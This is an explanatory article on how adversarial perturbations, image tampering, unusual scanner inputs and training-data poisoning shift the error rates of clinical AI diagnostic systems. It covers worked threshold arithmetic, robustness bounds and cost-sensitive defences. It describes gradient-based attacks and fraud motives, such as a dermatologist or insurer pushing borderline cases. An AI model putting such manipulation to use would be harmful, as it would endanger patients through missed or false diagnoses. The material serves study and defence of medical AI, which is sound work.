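# How adversarial inputs shift operating points of clinical AI decision-support systems

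## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of diagnostic error

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a score, flag, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. Most systems that read images or signals use a model to turn the input into a score, then flag every case that scores at or above a threshold. Such a system can make two kinds of error. It can flag a patient who does not have the disease (a false positive, or false alarm), or fail to flag a patient who does (a false negative, or missed finding). The rate of each error depends on the model, the threshold and the inputs, so it can change when the inputs change, even if the model and threshold stay the same. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed to make the system err.

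### From image to action

Breast screening is a good first example because screening services record every step. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, followed 10,889 women through a service in Aberdeen that used a commercial system called Mia alongside human readers. The mammographer takes four X-ray images of each woman, two of each breast, and Mia turns them into one number between 0 and 1. If the threshold were 0.30 and a woman's images scored 0.34 (illustrative figures, not Mia's own), Mia would flag her. Human readers judge the same images without seeing Mia's result. If they decide not to recall her for further tests, the flag sends her images to a panel of two or three senior readers, who see the suspicious regions outlined in yellow and decide whether to recall her.

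The panel of experienced people reviewed 1,345 flags, dismissed 1,290 and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. About nine in ten false alarms took the panel a minute or less, but 44 women were recalled needlessly. A woman whose images scored 0.28 was not flagged and got only the routine reading. Because nobody rechecks images that the software doesn't flag, the panel can't catch the software's misses, which matters once somebody can choose the direction of the error.

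Software can also be used at other points in the diagnostic process. In triage, it sorts people before a clinician has looked closely at any of them. Tuberculosis programmes, for example, run it on chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test. In countries where two people read every mammogram separately, software can replace one of them as a second reader. When the two readings disagree, further human readers decide, a step that screening services call arbitration. An alert runs in the background over a patient's record or a monitor's signal and interrupts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses the threshold. A language model may answer in plain text with a list of possible diagnoses, a use that Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) mention in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, alongside note-writing and conversations with patients.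 Sometimes software makes the diagnosis without a clinician reviewing its output. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the first image-reading system of this kind in April 2018.

### Counting the errors

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disease. These three numbers determine everything else in the table below, which assumes 10,000 patients, a prevalence of 1%, and sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

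| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed findings) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. People who meet this figure for the first time tend to suspect a slip in the arithmetic, since the system is "90% accurate" on any reading of the phrase. But the healthy outnumber the sick by 99 to 1, so a tenth of the healthy is a far larger group than nine tenths of the sick. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of these patients.)

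The flag rate is the share of all cases that the system flags, here 10.8%. Breast screening services call it the recall rate. In symbols:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ flag rate

If prevalence rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the positive predictive value increases to 50%. The same system would therefore seem unreliable in a screening van but fairly reliable in a specialist clinic, where the disease is more common.

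A hospital can count flagged cases immediately, but it can count missed ones only after the disease shows itself some other way, so the sensitivity it measures depends on how long it waits and what it counts as disease. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on the past mammograms of 115,973 British women. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they also counted cancers that came to light over the following 39 months, it was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The system's specificity was almost the same under both counts (94.1% and 94.3%).

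### Choosing an operating point

An operating point is the pair of sensitivity and specificity that a system has at its chosen threshold on a given population. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

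The AUC is useful for comparing models but does not show where on the curve a hospital is operating. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening software, criticizes the early literature in its field on this point: studies rarely fixed thresholds in advance, so the high AUCs they reported were a poor stand-in for performance in use.

Mia's maker supplies several preset thresholds, two of which can be compared using the Aberdeen figures. At the threshold the service used live, the panel had 1,345 extra cases to review and found 11 cancers. De Vries and colleagues calculate that at a stricter threshold it would have had 896 to review and found 10. Whether finding one more cancer justifies 449 more reviews is a value judgement that cannot be derived from an ROC curve.

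The right balance between the two errors depends a good deal on what happens after the software flags someone. For tuberculosis triage, the World Health Organization (WHO) has asked for at least 90% sensitivity but only 70% specificity, according to the review *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* (2026). In the table above, 70% specificity would mean 2,970 false alarms instead of 990. Programmes can accept that because the next step is a laboratory test that clears most of those people, while anyone the software misses may go home with an infectious disease. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* explains that WHO recommends local studies to find the right threshold for each population and setting. WHO does not name a score at which software should reach the 90% and 70% figures.

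A second reader in breast screening has much less room for extra flags. Each disagreement with the first reader can go to arbitration, so software that flags twice as many women as a person would soon take up all the arbitrators' time. Researchers therefore tie the threshold to human behaviour. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (2024) set it to match the average specificity of the first human readers. Kelly and colleagues, in a live test that did not affect anyone's care, aimed for a flag rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Arbitration can still grow when the software stays close to the human balance. In their simulation on past mammograms, using software as the second reader cut human reads before arbitration by 46% but raised arbitration reads by 60%.

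No score on a diagnostic AI system's scale is a natural dividing line between health and disease, and one product may need several thresholds. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dahlblom that simulated three uses of Transpara, a system that scores mammography examinations out of 10. For triage, a score of 3 or less cleared a woman with no human reading. When Transpara was one of two readers, a score of 8.74 or more sent her images to a consensus discussion. When it was the only reader, a score of 7.57 or more counted as abnormal. Other studies of the product used different thresholds. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports triage thresholds of 5 and 7 and a standalone threshold of 9.

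Language models fit this scheme less neatly. A model that answers "probably viral, no antibiotics" shows no score, so the hospital has no threshold to adjust. Researchers can still calculate sensitivity and specificity by checking its answers for patients with and without the disease, but this gives them a single operating point rather than the curve they can get from an image model.

### Four ways the errors can change

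Suppose the woman whose images scored 0.34 does have cancer. Someone with access to her image file could lower the score to 0.20 by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see. A small change to an input that leaves the visible medical content as it was is called a perturbation. A radiologist could still find the tumour. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in the opposite direction. A model classified a photograph of a harmless mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of calculated noise, the model classified it as malignant with 100% confidence. According to the paper, such noise has almost no chance of arising by accident.

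Adversarial perturbations can be noise, but rotating a photograph to a particular angle or changing the wording of a text can also work. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a model that estimates the risk of opioid abuse from a patient's notes. It rates the risk high when the notes mention "back pain" and "alcohol abuse", and low when those terms are changed to "lumbago" and "alcohol dependence", though both versions would mean much the same to a doctor.

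Content tampering adds or removes the medical finding itself. Somebody could erase a tumour from a breast image or draw one into an image of a healthy breast. *Jekyll* (2021) explored such attacks, with medical fraud as the motive, using generative models (programs that produce realistic images). In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) showed manipulated images to human readers as well as a model. The difference between tampering and perturbation matters most for human review. A radiologist who checks a perturbed image has a fair chance of catching the software's mistake. A tampered image gives the radiologist and the software the same false evidence, so both may misdiagnose the patient even if they interpret the image correctly.

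Unusual inputs, which differ from the data developers used to build the system but are not intended to cause harm, can change its error rates substantially. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) applied one threshold to images from several makers' machines. The software flagged 5.0% of cases from Philips machines and 23.5% of cases from Siemens machines. Differences among the women may explain some of the gap, since the study drew on more than one site, but 12 of the 16 screening-detected cancers that the software did not flag were on Philips images.

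Some unusual inputs differ from adversarial ones only in intention. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson defends a broad definition under which data are adversarial if somebody crafted or chose them to influence the algorithm, even if the data are natural. For example, a photograph of a mole at an odd angle is adversarial if the doctor tried several angles and kept the one that the model called malignant. The same photograph, with the same score, would be unusual but not adversarial if the doctor's hand had slipped.

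Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, serves here only as a contrast, because it changes the model and not the patient's input. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical insider who adds 250 doctored images to a training set of a million, after which the trained model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. A check of those patients' scans would find no alterations, because the attack doesn't require any.

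### Who would alter an input, and why

When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper, they knew of no thorough discussion of attacks on medical systems in the machine-learning literature. That paper and another in 2019 gave the first full account of the motives for such attacks, starting with money. Americans spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Once an insurer makes payment depend on a diagnostic model's output, both sides have a reason to influence that output, because doctors and hospitals gain when a claim is approved and the insurer gains when it is refused.

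Different attackers can want opposite errors. In an example from the 2018 paper, a dermatologist is paid for each procedure, but the insurer requires a model to confirm that surgery is needed. The dermatologist adds noise to images of harmless moles, which increases false positives. The example is based on a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after more than three thousand unnecessary operations. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease could instead perturb mildly positive images, which would increase false negatives. A company testing a cancer drug might alter post-treatment scans so that the software measures less tumour. All of these attackers would do best to target borderline cases, where specialists already disagree and an auditor would struggle to prove that the output was wrong.

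People can have motives other than greed for manipulating a model's inputs. In the 2019 paper, Finlayson and colleagues describe a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller, knows that the insurer's risk model will reject the request, and enters the phrases or billing codes that secure approval. A patient could similarly misdescribe symptoms to a triage chatbot to get a drug or a referral.

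Much of this resembles existing practice in medical billing. Finlayson told Axios for *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that existing billing games could count as "proto-adversarial attacks". Some are plain fraud, such as upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. Others are harder to condemn. The 2019 paper cites advice on the Endocrine Society's website to bill for the component diseases of "metabolic syndrome", which the patient does have, rather than for the syndrome itself when the patient has obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination.

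These papers offer less support for sabotage than for any other motive, though it is the one most people think of first. Abtahi and colleagues do include harming patients and damaging an institution among the goals of insiders who poison training data. Finlayson thought attacks on diagnostic systems to hurt people were possible but not particularly likely, and compared them with attacks on pacemakers, which had been feasible for over a decade but had tempted few people. In the *FAQ* he called the imaging scenarios hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals. He also expected doctors to be more comfortable choosing a flattering angle than submitting a fake. The 2019 paper likewise reported no known sophisticated attack in health care; a later section covers the record since then. When asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest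 concern about machine learning in medicine, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and put shifts in the data first. He wanted hospitals to ask whether the people who send data into a system have the same interests as the people who run it.

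## The mathematics of how changed inputs move error rates

An altered image and an unfamiliar scanner both affect a diagnostic system's error rates by changing its scores, so the same arithmetic applies to both. The effect depends on whose scores move and in which direction. If every patient's score rises or falls by the same amount, the system moves to a different point on the same ROC curve, and a new threshold can undo the shift. If the scores of diseased and healthy patients move towards each other, the curve itself gets worse, and changing the threshold can't restore the lost separation.

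### A worked example

Suppose that healthy patients' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0, that diseased patients' scores follow one with mean 2.563, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1.282, halfway between the means. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 90%, so 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 1% produce the familiar 10 missed findings and 990 false positives. (Unlike Mia's scores, these can take any value. Many models calculate an unbounded score of this kind and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 in a final step.)

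Let Φ(x) stand for the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. Then:

sensitivity = Φ(diseased mean − threshold)

specificity = Φ(threshold − healthy mean)

AUC = Φ((diseased mean − healthy mean) ÷ √2)

The AUC depends on the gap between the means and not on the threshold.

| Change in scores | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed findings | False positives | AUC |
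|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 10 | 990 | 0.965 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 96.3% | 78.3% | 4 | 2,150 | 0.965 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 78.3% | 96.3% | 22 | 370 | 0.965 |
| Diseased fall by 0.5, healthy rise by 0.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 22 | 2,150 | 0.865 |

Adding 0.5 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.782. The system finds about six more of the 100 cases of disease, but false positives more than double. The flag rate rises from 10.8% to 22.5%, and the positive predictive value falls from 8.3% to 4.3%. Subtracting 0.5 reduces false alarms but more than doubles the number of missed findings. Neither shift changes the AUC, so an auditor who tracked only the AUC would miss both.

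When the two groups move towards each other, the gap between the means shrinks to 1.563. The system produces the extra false alarms of the upward shift and the extra misses of the downward shift, with no reduction in either type of error to offset them.

### What a new threshold can repair

If all scores rise by 0.5, the hospital can raise the threshold by 0.5 as well, to 1.782, and both rates return to exactly 90%. This doesn't require normally distributed scores, because an ROC curve depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, and any change that preserves the order preserves the curve. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found roughly this pattern when a mammography model was applied to images from new scanners. The AUC changed little, but the balance of sensitivity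 and specificity shifted.

Damage to the curve is different because no threshold in the example gives the hospital both 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. To get its 90% sensitivity back, the hospital must lower the threshold to 0.782, which reduces specificity to 61.1% and produces about 3,850 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 1.782 instead gives 90% specificity but leaves 39 of 100 findings missed.

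Most real changes will both move the system along its curve and change the curve itself. Suppose an attacker wants missed findings and lowers only the diseased patients' scores, again by 0.5. Sensitivity falls to 78.3%, specificity stays at 90%, and the AUC falls to about 0.928. Lowering the threshold to 0.782 restores the sensitivity but produces about 1,160 more false alarms than before the attack. In general, the average of the two groups' shifts moves the system along its curve, and the difference between them changes the curve. Attackers tend to cause damage because they choose whose inputs to alter, whereas a scanner that darkens every image does so regardless of who is ill.

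A shift can also affect only some patients. If one of a hospital's two scanners adds 0.5 to every score, the model still ranks patients as well as before within each scanner, but a single threshold no longer suits both. The hospital needs either a threshold for each scanner or a way to put the scores back on one scale.

Moving a threshold can't lower sensitivity and specificity together. If both have fallen on comparable patients, the model's ranking of patients must have got worse, so the fall in accuracy isn't merely a threshold problem. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports what looks like such a case. In a model that sorted patients into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia, a small perturbation cut accuracy from 78% to 42% on normal patients and from 100% to 72% on COVID-19 patients.

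That result is a little ambiguous, though, because it depends on what counts as positive. The system classified 13 of the COVID-19 patients and 24 of the normal ones as "other pneumonia". It missed those 13 if its job was to identify COVID-19, but if its job was to flag any illness, it still flagged them, and most of the harm came from false alarms. The same perturbation can therefore look like damage to the curve or movement along it.

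A recovery in overall accuracy also does not show that the threshold caused the drop. In the worked example, the damage lowers accuracy from 90% to 78.3%, but the hospital could raise it to 99% by flagging nobody.

### How a perturbation pushes a score across the threshold

An attacker can use the model's gradient to find which pixels to change, and in which direction, to move a score. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. Brightening pixels with positive gradients and darkening those with negative ones raises the score, and doing the reverse lowers it. *AdAUC* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual iterative form of this attack, in which the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and steps again, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

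*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses "directional" for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, such as "benign" for a malignant tumour. These attacks matter most for operating points because they are designed to raise one type of error. An attacker without access to the model can sometimes calculate a perturbation on a different model that also works on the target.

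An attack can move the score with changes too small to see because there are so many of them. Take an image with 10,000 pixels, in which the largest permitted change to any one pixel moves the score by 0.0001. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 1. If their directions are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. This is why ordinary noise of the same strength rarely has the same effect as an attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska based a detector on this difference. Adding random noise hardly alters the prediction for a clean image, but it tends to disrupt an attacker's aligned changes and send the prediction back towards the original answer.

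Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, measure how sensitive a classifier's predicted probabilities are to tiny changes in an image. With two classes, only changes along the gradient of the difference between the classes' raw scores matter. Sensitivity is the square of that gradient multiplied by the two predicted probabilities. The product of the probabilities is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so for the same gradient, the probabilities of an undecided case are far more sensitive. They caution that this holds only for very small changes. The effect of a larger change also depends on its sign, how far the case is from the decision boundary, and how the gradient changes along the way.

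#### Why borderline cases flip first

A perturbation of limited strength can flip only cases whose scores are close enough to the decision threshold. Suppose an attacker in the worked example can move any score by up to 0.5. The patients at risk are diseased patients who score between 1.282 and 1.782 and healthy patients who score between 0.782 and 1.282, which is 11.7% of each group. The attacker cannot turn any other correct result into an error.

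A patient's score is a useful but inexact guide to vulnerability, because the relevant distance is measured in the image, not in the score. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes. The classification of a patient with a score of 1.8 may be easier to flip than that of a patient with a score of 1.4 if the gradient is much steeper around the first patient's image.

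Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, define the boundary susceptibility probability as the chance that some permitted change to a random input would produce the opposite answer. They prove bounds on how far a classifier's error rate under the worst permitted changes exceeds the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on unaltered inputs. The gap is at most the sum of the classifier's excess error on unaltered inputs and its boundary susceptibility probability, and at least half that sum. So a model can be nearly perfect on clean images and still do badly under attack if many patients lie close to its boundary.

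Better training doesn't always make a classifier both accurate and robust to attack. When a small pocket of diseased cases is surrounded by healthy ones that look similar, a classifier can label the whole region healthy and miss those patients, or it can draw a boundary around the pocket, which leaves more cases close enough to a boundary for an attacker to push them across. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case some trade-off of this kind remains even if the designer knows the data distribution exactly.

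#### Why one error can be cheaper to cause

The two errors were equally easy to cause in the example because the threshold was halfway between the means. If a screening programme lowers the threshold to 0.782 to catch more disease, the typical diseased patient scores 1.781 above it, while the typical healthy patient scores only 0.782 below it. An attacker who can move scores by 0.5 can then flip the results of 17.2% of healthy patients but only 6.3% of diseased patients. With a threshold above the midpoint, the attacker can flip a larger share of diseased patients' results than of healthy patients'.

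An attacker can therefore cause false alarms more easily than missed cases in a tuberculosis programme that chooses high sensitivity. The reverse is true of a system tuned for few false alarms. Of the attackers described earlier, the dermatologist would benefit from a low threshold and the insurer from a high one. Whoever sets the threshold also affects, probably without meaning to, how difficult each kind of fraud is.

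### Worst-case sensitivity and specificity

It is possible to state a system's resistance to attack separately for each error. First, the tester fixes a perturbation limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel. Worst-case sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system would flag whatever change an attacker made within that limit. Worst-case specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system would leave unflagged whatever the change. In symbols, with x for the patient's image and δ for the change:

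worst-case sensitivity = share of diseased patients for whom the lowest score of x + δ is at or above the threshold

worst-case specificity = share of healthy patients for whom the highest score of x + δ is below the threshold

With a limit of zero, these are the ordinary sensitivity and specificity. Both can only fall as the limit grows.

In the worked example, if an attacker can move any score by up to 0.5, both figures are 78.3%. These are the same rates as when the two groups moved towards each other. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) explains the match by showing that, for normally distributed data and a single threshold, letting an attacker move scores by up to ε is mathematically the same as moving each group's mean towards the other by ε. The damaged curve is therefore what an unrestricted attacker would produce.

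To produce both worst-case figures at once, an attacker would have to know which patients were ill, alter every patient's image, and want both kinds of error, and few attackers would meet all three conditions. An insurer looking for grounds to refuse claims would push scores down, which would reduce sensitivity to its worst case but leave specificity the same or improve it. The two figures are better read as separate limits on what two different attackers could do than as an operating point that a hospital might reach.

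The choice of perturbation limit is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to report results for a range of limits. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a curve that shows the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. Testers could draw one curve for diseased patients and another for healthy ones. The paper also points out that attacks only estimate the true curve. If one attack fails to change the model's answer for an image, another might still succeed, so worst-case figures from such tests are too favourable by an unknown amount. Certification methods prove that no change within a given distance can alter the answer, but they can't always prove this for images that are in fact safe, so their figures can be too pessimistic.

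### When an attacker alters only a few inputs

So far the attacker has been able to alter anyone's image. A more plausible attacker alters a few. Let a be the share of diseased patients whose inputs the attacker alters. If the attacker picks them without regard to their scores, then:

observed sensitivity = (1 − a) × clean sensitivity + a × attacked sensitivity

The attacked sensitivity is the system's sensitivity on the altered inputs alone. The same formula works for specificity, with the share of healthy patients in place of *a*.

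Suppose a is 1% and the attack always succeeds, so sensitivity on attacked images is zero. Observed sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.1%, or to 89% if the attacker alters only images that the system would have flagged. The system misses every attacked case, but overall sensitivity drops by at most one percentage point.

A 0.9 percentage point drop in sensitivity would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 diseased patients, the standard error of a 90% sensitivity is 3 points. For the drop to be twice the standard error, a hospital would need about 4,400 diseased patients, which means screening about 440,000 people at 1% prevalence. The same attack on 1% of healthy patients would be easier to notice, since it would add about 89 flags for every 10,000 people screened.

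In a test, the obvious remedy is to count errors on the altered inputs separately. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), which studies intrusion detection in vehicle networks, uses only altered messages to calculate how often an attack makes harmless messages look malicious and how often it makes malicious ones look harmless. A hospital can't do the same with live patients because it doesn't know which inputs have been altered.

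Aggregate figures can also change little when an attack affects a large part of the diseased group, if that group is small. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) describes attacks on models that classify each pixel of a tissue image. Accuracy fell to 62% on tumour pixels in one dataset and to 45% on cancer pixels in another. Overall accuracy stayed between 96% and 99% because most pixels showed healthy tissue, which the attack did not target.

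### Does a stable AUC show that a system is safe?

The AUC does not reliably show changes in error rates. In the worked example, false positives can double without changing it. The AUC can also change little when an attack affects only some patients. It is an average over diseased patients, so it follows the same formula as sensitivity. If an attacker pushes 1% of diseased patients to the very bottom of the ranking, the AUC falls only from 0.965 to 0.955.

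An attack can raise the AUC while lowering accuracy. In a small example from Hou and colleagues, accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762. These numbers are consistent with a set of ten cases, three of them positive, which form 21 pairs of one positive and one negative case. After the attack, two more cases are on the wrong side of the threshold, but one more pair is in the right order. This can happen because accuracy depends on where cases fall relative to the threshold, while the AUC depends on how they rank relative to each other.

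Hou and colleagues concluded that training a model to keep its accuracy under attack may not protect its AUC, and they designed a training method that targets the AUC directly. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, asked how cheaply an attacker could ruin it. They consider 99 negative cases that score 0.01 and a single positive case that scores 0.99, which gives a perfect AUC of 1. The attacker moves the positive case down to 0.0198 and all the negatives up to the same value. On their count the AUC is now 0. (They treat a tie as a failure. Under the usual convention it would be 0.5, but the slightest further push would make it 0.)

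Nearly all of the change falls on one patient, so the average squared change over all 100 cases is small, below 0.01. A limit on the average change is therefore a poor safeguard when disease is rare. Dai and colleagues propose separate limits for positive and negative cases, so that an attacker can't offset large changes to the few positive cases by leaving the many negative ones almost unchanged.

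A stable AUC is evidence that the model still ranks patients about as well as before, so any threshold problem can probably be fixed. But ROC curves of different shapes can have the same area under them, and safety depends on the sensitivity and specificity at the hospital's own threshold for the patients whose inputs have changed.

### Giving the two errors different costs

A classifier can make fewer errors overall under attack by making more errors on the rarer group. Dobriban and colleagues calculate which threshold produces the fewest errors, with and without an attacker. The same threshold is best in both situations if the two groups are the same size. Otherwise, the attacker's presence moves the best threshold, so no classifier can achieve the lowest error rate in both, regardless of data or computing power.

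In the worked example, with 1% prevalence, the formula puts the threshold that minimizes total errors on clean inputs at 3.07, where sensitivity is only 30%. If an attacker can move any score by 0.5, the best threshold rises to 4.22, and sensitivity on clean inputs falls to about 5%. The calculation is correct, but it yields such low sensitivities because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and patients without cancer outnumber those with it 99 to 1.

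Cost-sensitive robustness gives each type of error its own weight. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, introduced a version with mathematical guarantees for neural networks. It uses a cost matrix, a table of the harm done when an attacker turns one class into another, with zero for errors that don't matter. Their "robust cost" is the total cost of all the errors that the method can't rule out, divided by the number of cases for which some error matters. They trained models both to keep this figure low and to classify clean images correctly. They tested the models on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, for which they had to make up the costs.

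Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the idea to larger models and to medical images. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. The larger the majority, the further an attacker must move the image to change the answer. If there are two classes and p is the share of copies that receive the winning answer, the guaranteed distance is the strength of the noise multiplied by the value of x for which Φ(x) = p. With noise of strength 0.5, a 90% majority guarantees a distance of 0.64, and a distance of 0.5 requires a majority of about 84%.

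They also define a distance that covers only the harmful errors and can be longer than the ordinary one. When the only choices are benign and malignant, the two distances are the same because there is only one possible wrong answer, so any benefit must come from training. For a dataset of pigmented skin lesions, Xin and colleagues weighted the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse, and compared eight training methods.

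All eight methods had similar overall accuracy, between 80.5% and 83.2%, but their sensitivity to malignant lesions ranged from 0.8% to 41.3%. The best was the new method, which trains the model to widen the guaranteed distance specifically for malignant lesions. It guaranteed that no perturbation up to the limit would produce a "benign" answer for 34.4% of malignant lesions, compared with 0.8% for the worst method. An ordinary model without this training had a sensitivity of 39.3%, but only 3.4% of the lesions it called malignant were malignant, compared with 52% for the new method. The new method's gain over the ordinary model was therefore almost entirely in fewer false alarms, and it still missed 59% of malignant lesions before any attack.

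## How false alarms and missed findings are weighed

When every score in the worked example rises by 0.5, the system finds six more cases of disease and raises 1,160 more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity describe that change but don't measure whether it leaves patients better off, which depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. Anyone who sets a threshold makes a judgment about this, even if only implicitly.

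### From harms to a threshold

Let C_FP be the harm of a false positive and C_FN the harm of a missed finding, measured in the same unit. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability q. A flag does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm is (1 − q) × C_FP. Leaving the patient unflagged does harm only if the disease is present, so its expected harm is q × C_FN. Flagging is the less harmful choice when:

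q × C_FN > (1 − q) × C_FP

Solving for q gives the decision rule:

q > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p, which depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Conversely, a doctor who acts on any probability above 10%, and on none below it, is treating one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms.

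*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, often with a 10% threshold. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold allows 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold allows three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

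Most flags from diagnostic software lead to another test rather than directly to an operation. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two threshold probabilities for this situation, one between doing nothing and testing, and a higher one between testing and treating immediately. A screening flag usually involves the lower threshold, in which case C_FP is the harm of an unnecessary test.

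### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio to score a whole system. With n patients, of whom TP are true positives and FP are false positives:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The last factor equals C_FP ÷ C_FN, so it expresses each false positive as a fraction of a correctly detected case. The score is zero for a system that flags nobody and equals the prevalence for a perfect system.

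Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 10% risk threshold, it flagged 414 of those women and 164 with benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to finding about 14 more malignancies per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery. The difference is small because nearly half the women had cancer, so operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy.

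The table below gives scores per 10,000 patients for the four situations in the worked example. One missed finding counts as much as 99 false alarms in the first set of scores (p = 1%) and as much as 49 in the second (p = 2%).

| Change in scores | Missed findings | False positives | Net benefit at 99 to 1 | Net benefit at 49 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 80.0 | 69.8 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 4 | 2,150 | 74.5 | 52.4 |
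| All fall by 0.5 | 22 | 370 | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Diseased fall, healthy rise (two-sided attack) | 22 | 2,150 | 56.6 | 34.4 |

At 99 to 1, the clean system scores 90 − 990/99 = 80, the same as a system that found 80 cases and raised no false alarms. At 49 to 1, it does slightly worse than the system whose scores have all fallen, because 1.282 is not the best threshold for that weight. With false alarms counted more heavily, the best threshold is about 1.556, which would score 72.2. The original threshold is 0.27 below this. The fall in scores has the same effect as raising the threshold to 1.782, which is 0.23 too high and therefore slightly closer to the best.

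Either one-way shift can be better than the clean system, depending on how many false alarms a missed finding counts as. The downward shift is better below about 53 false alarms, and the upward shift is better above about 185. The two-sided attack is worse than the clean system at every weight because it increases both missed findings and false alarms.

### Decision curves

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to compare systems without choosing a single relative weight for false alarms and missed findings. They assume that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment reflects how that patient weighs the two errors. They then calculate net benefit across a range of these probabilities and plot the results as a curve.

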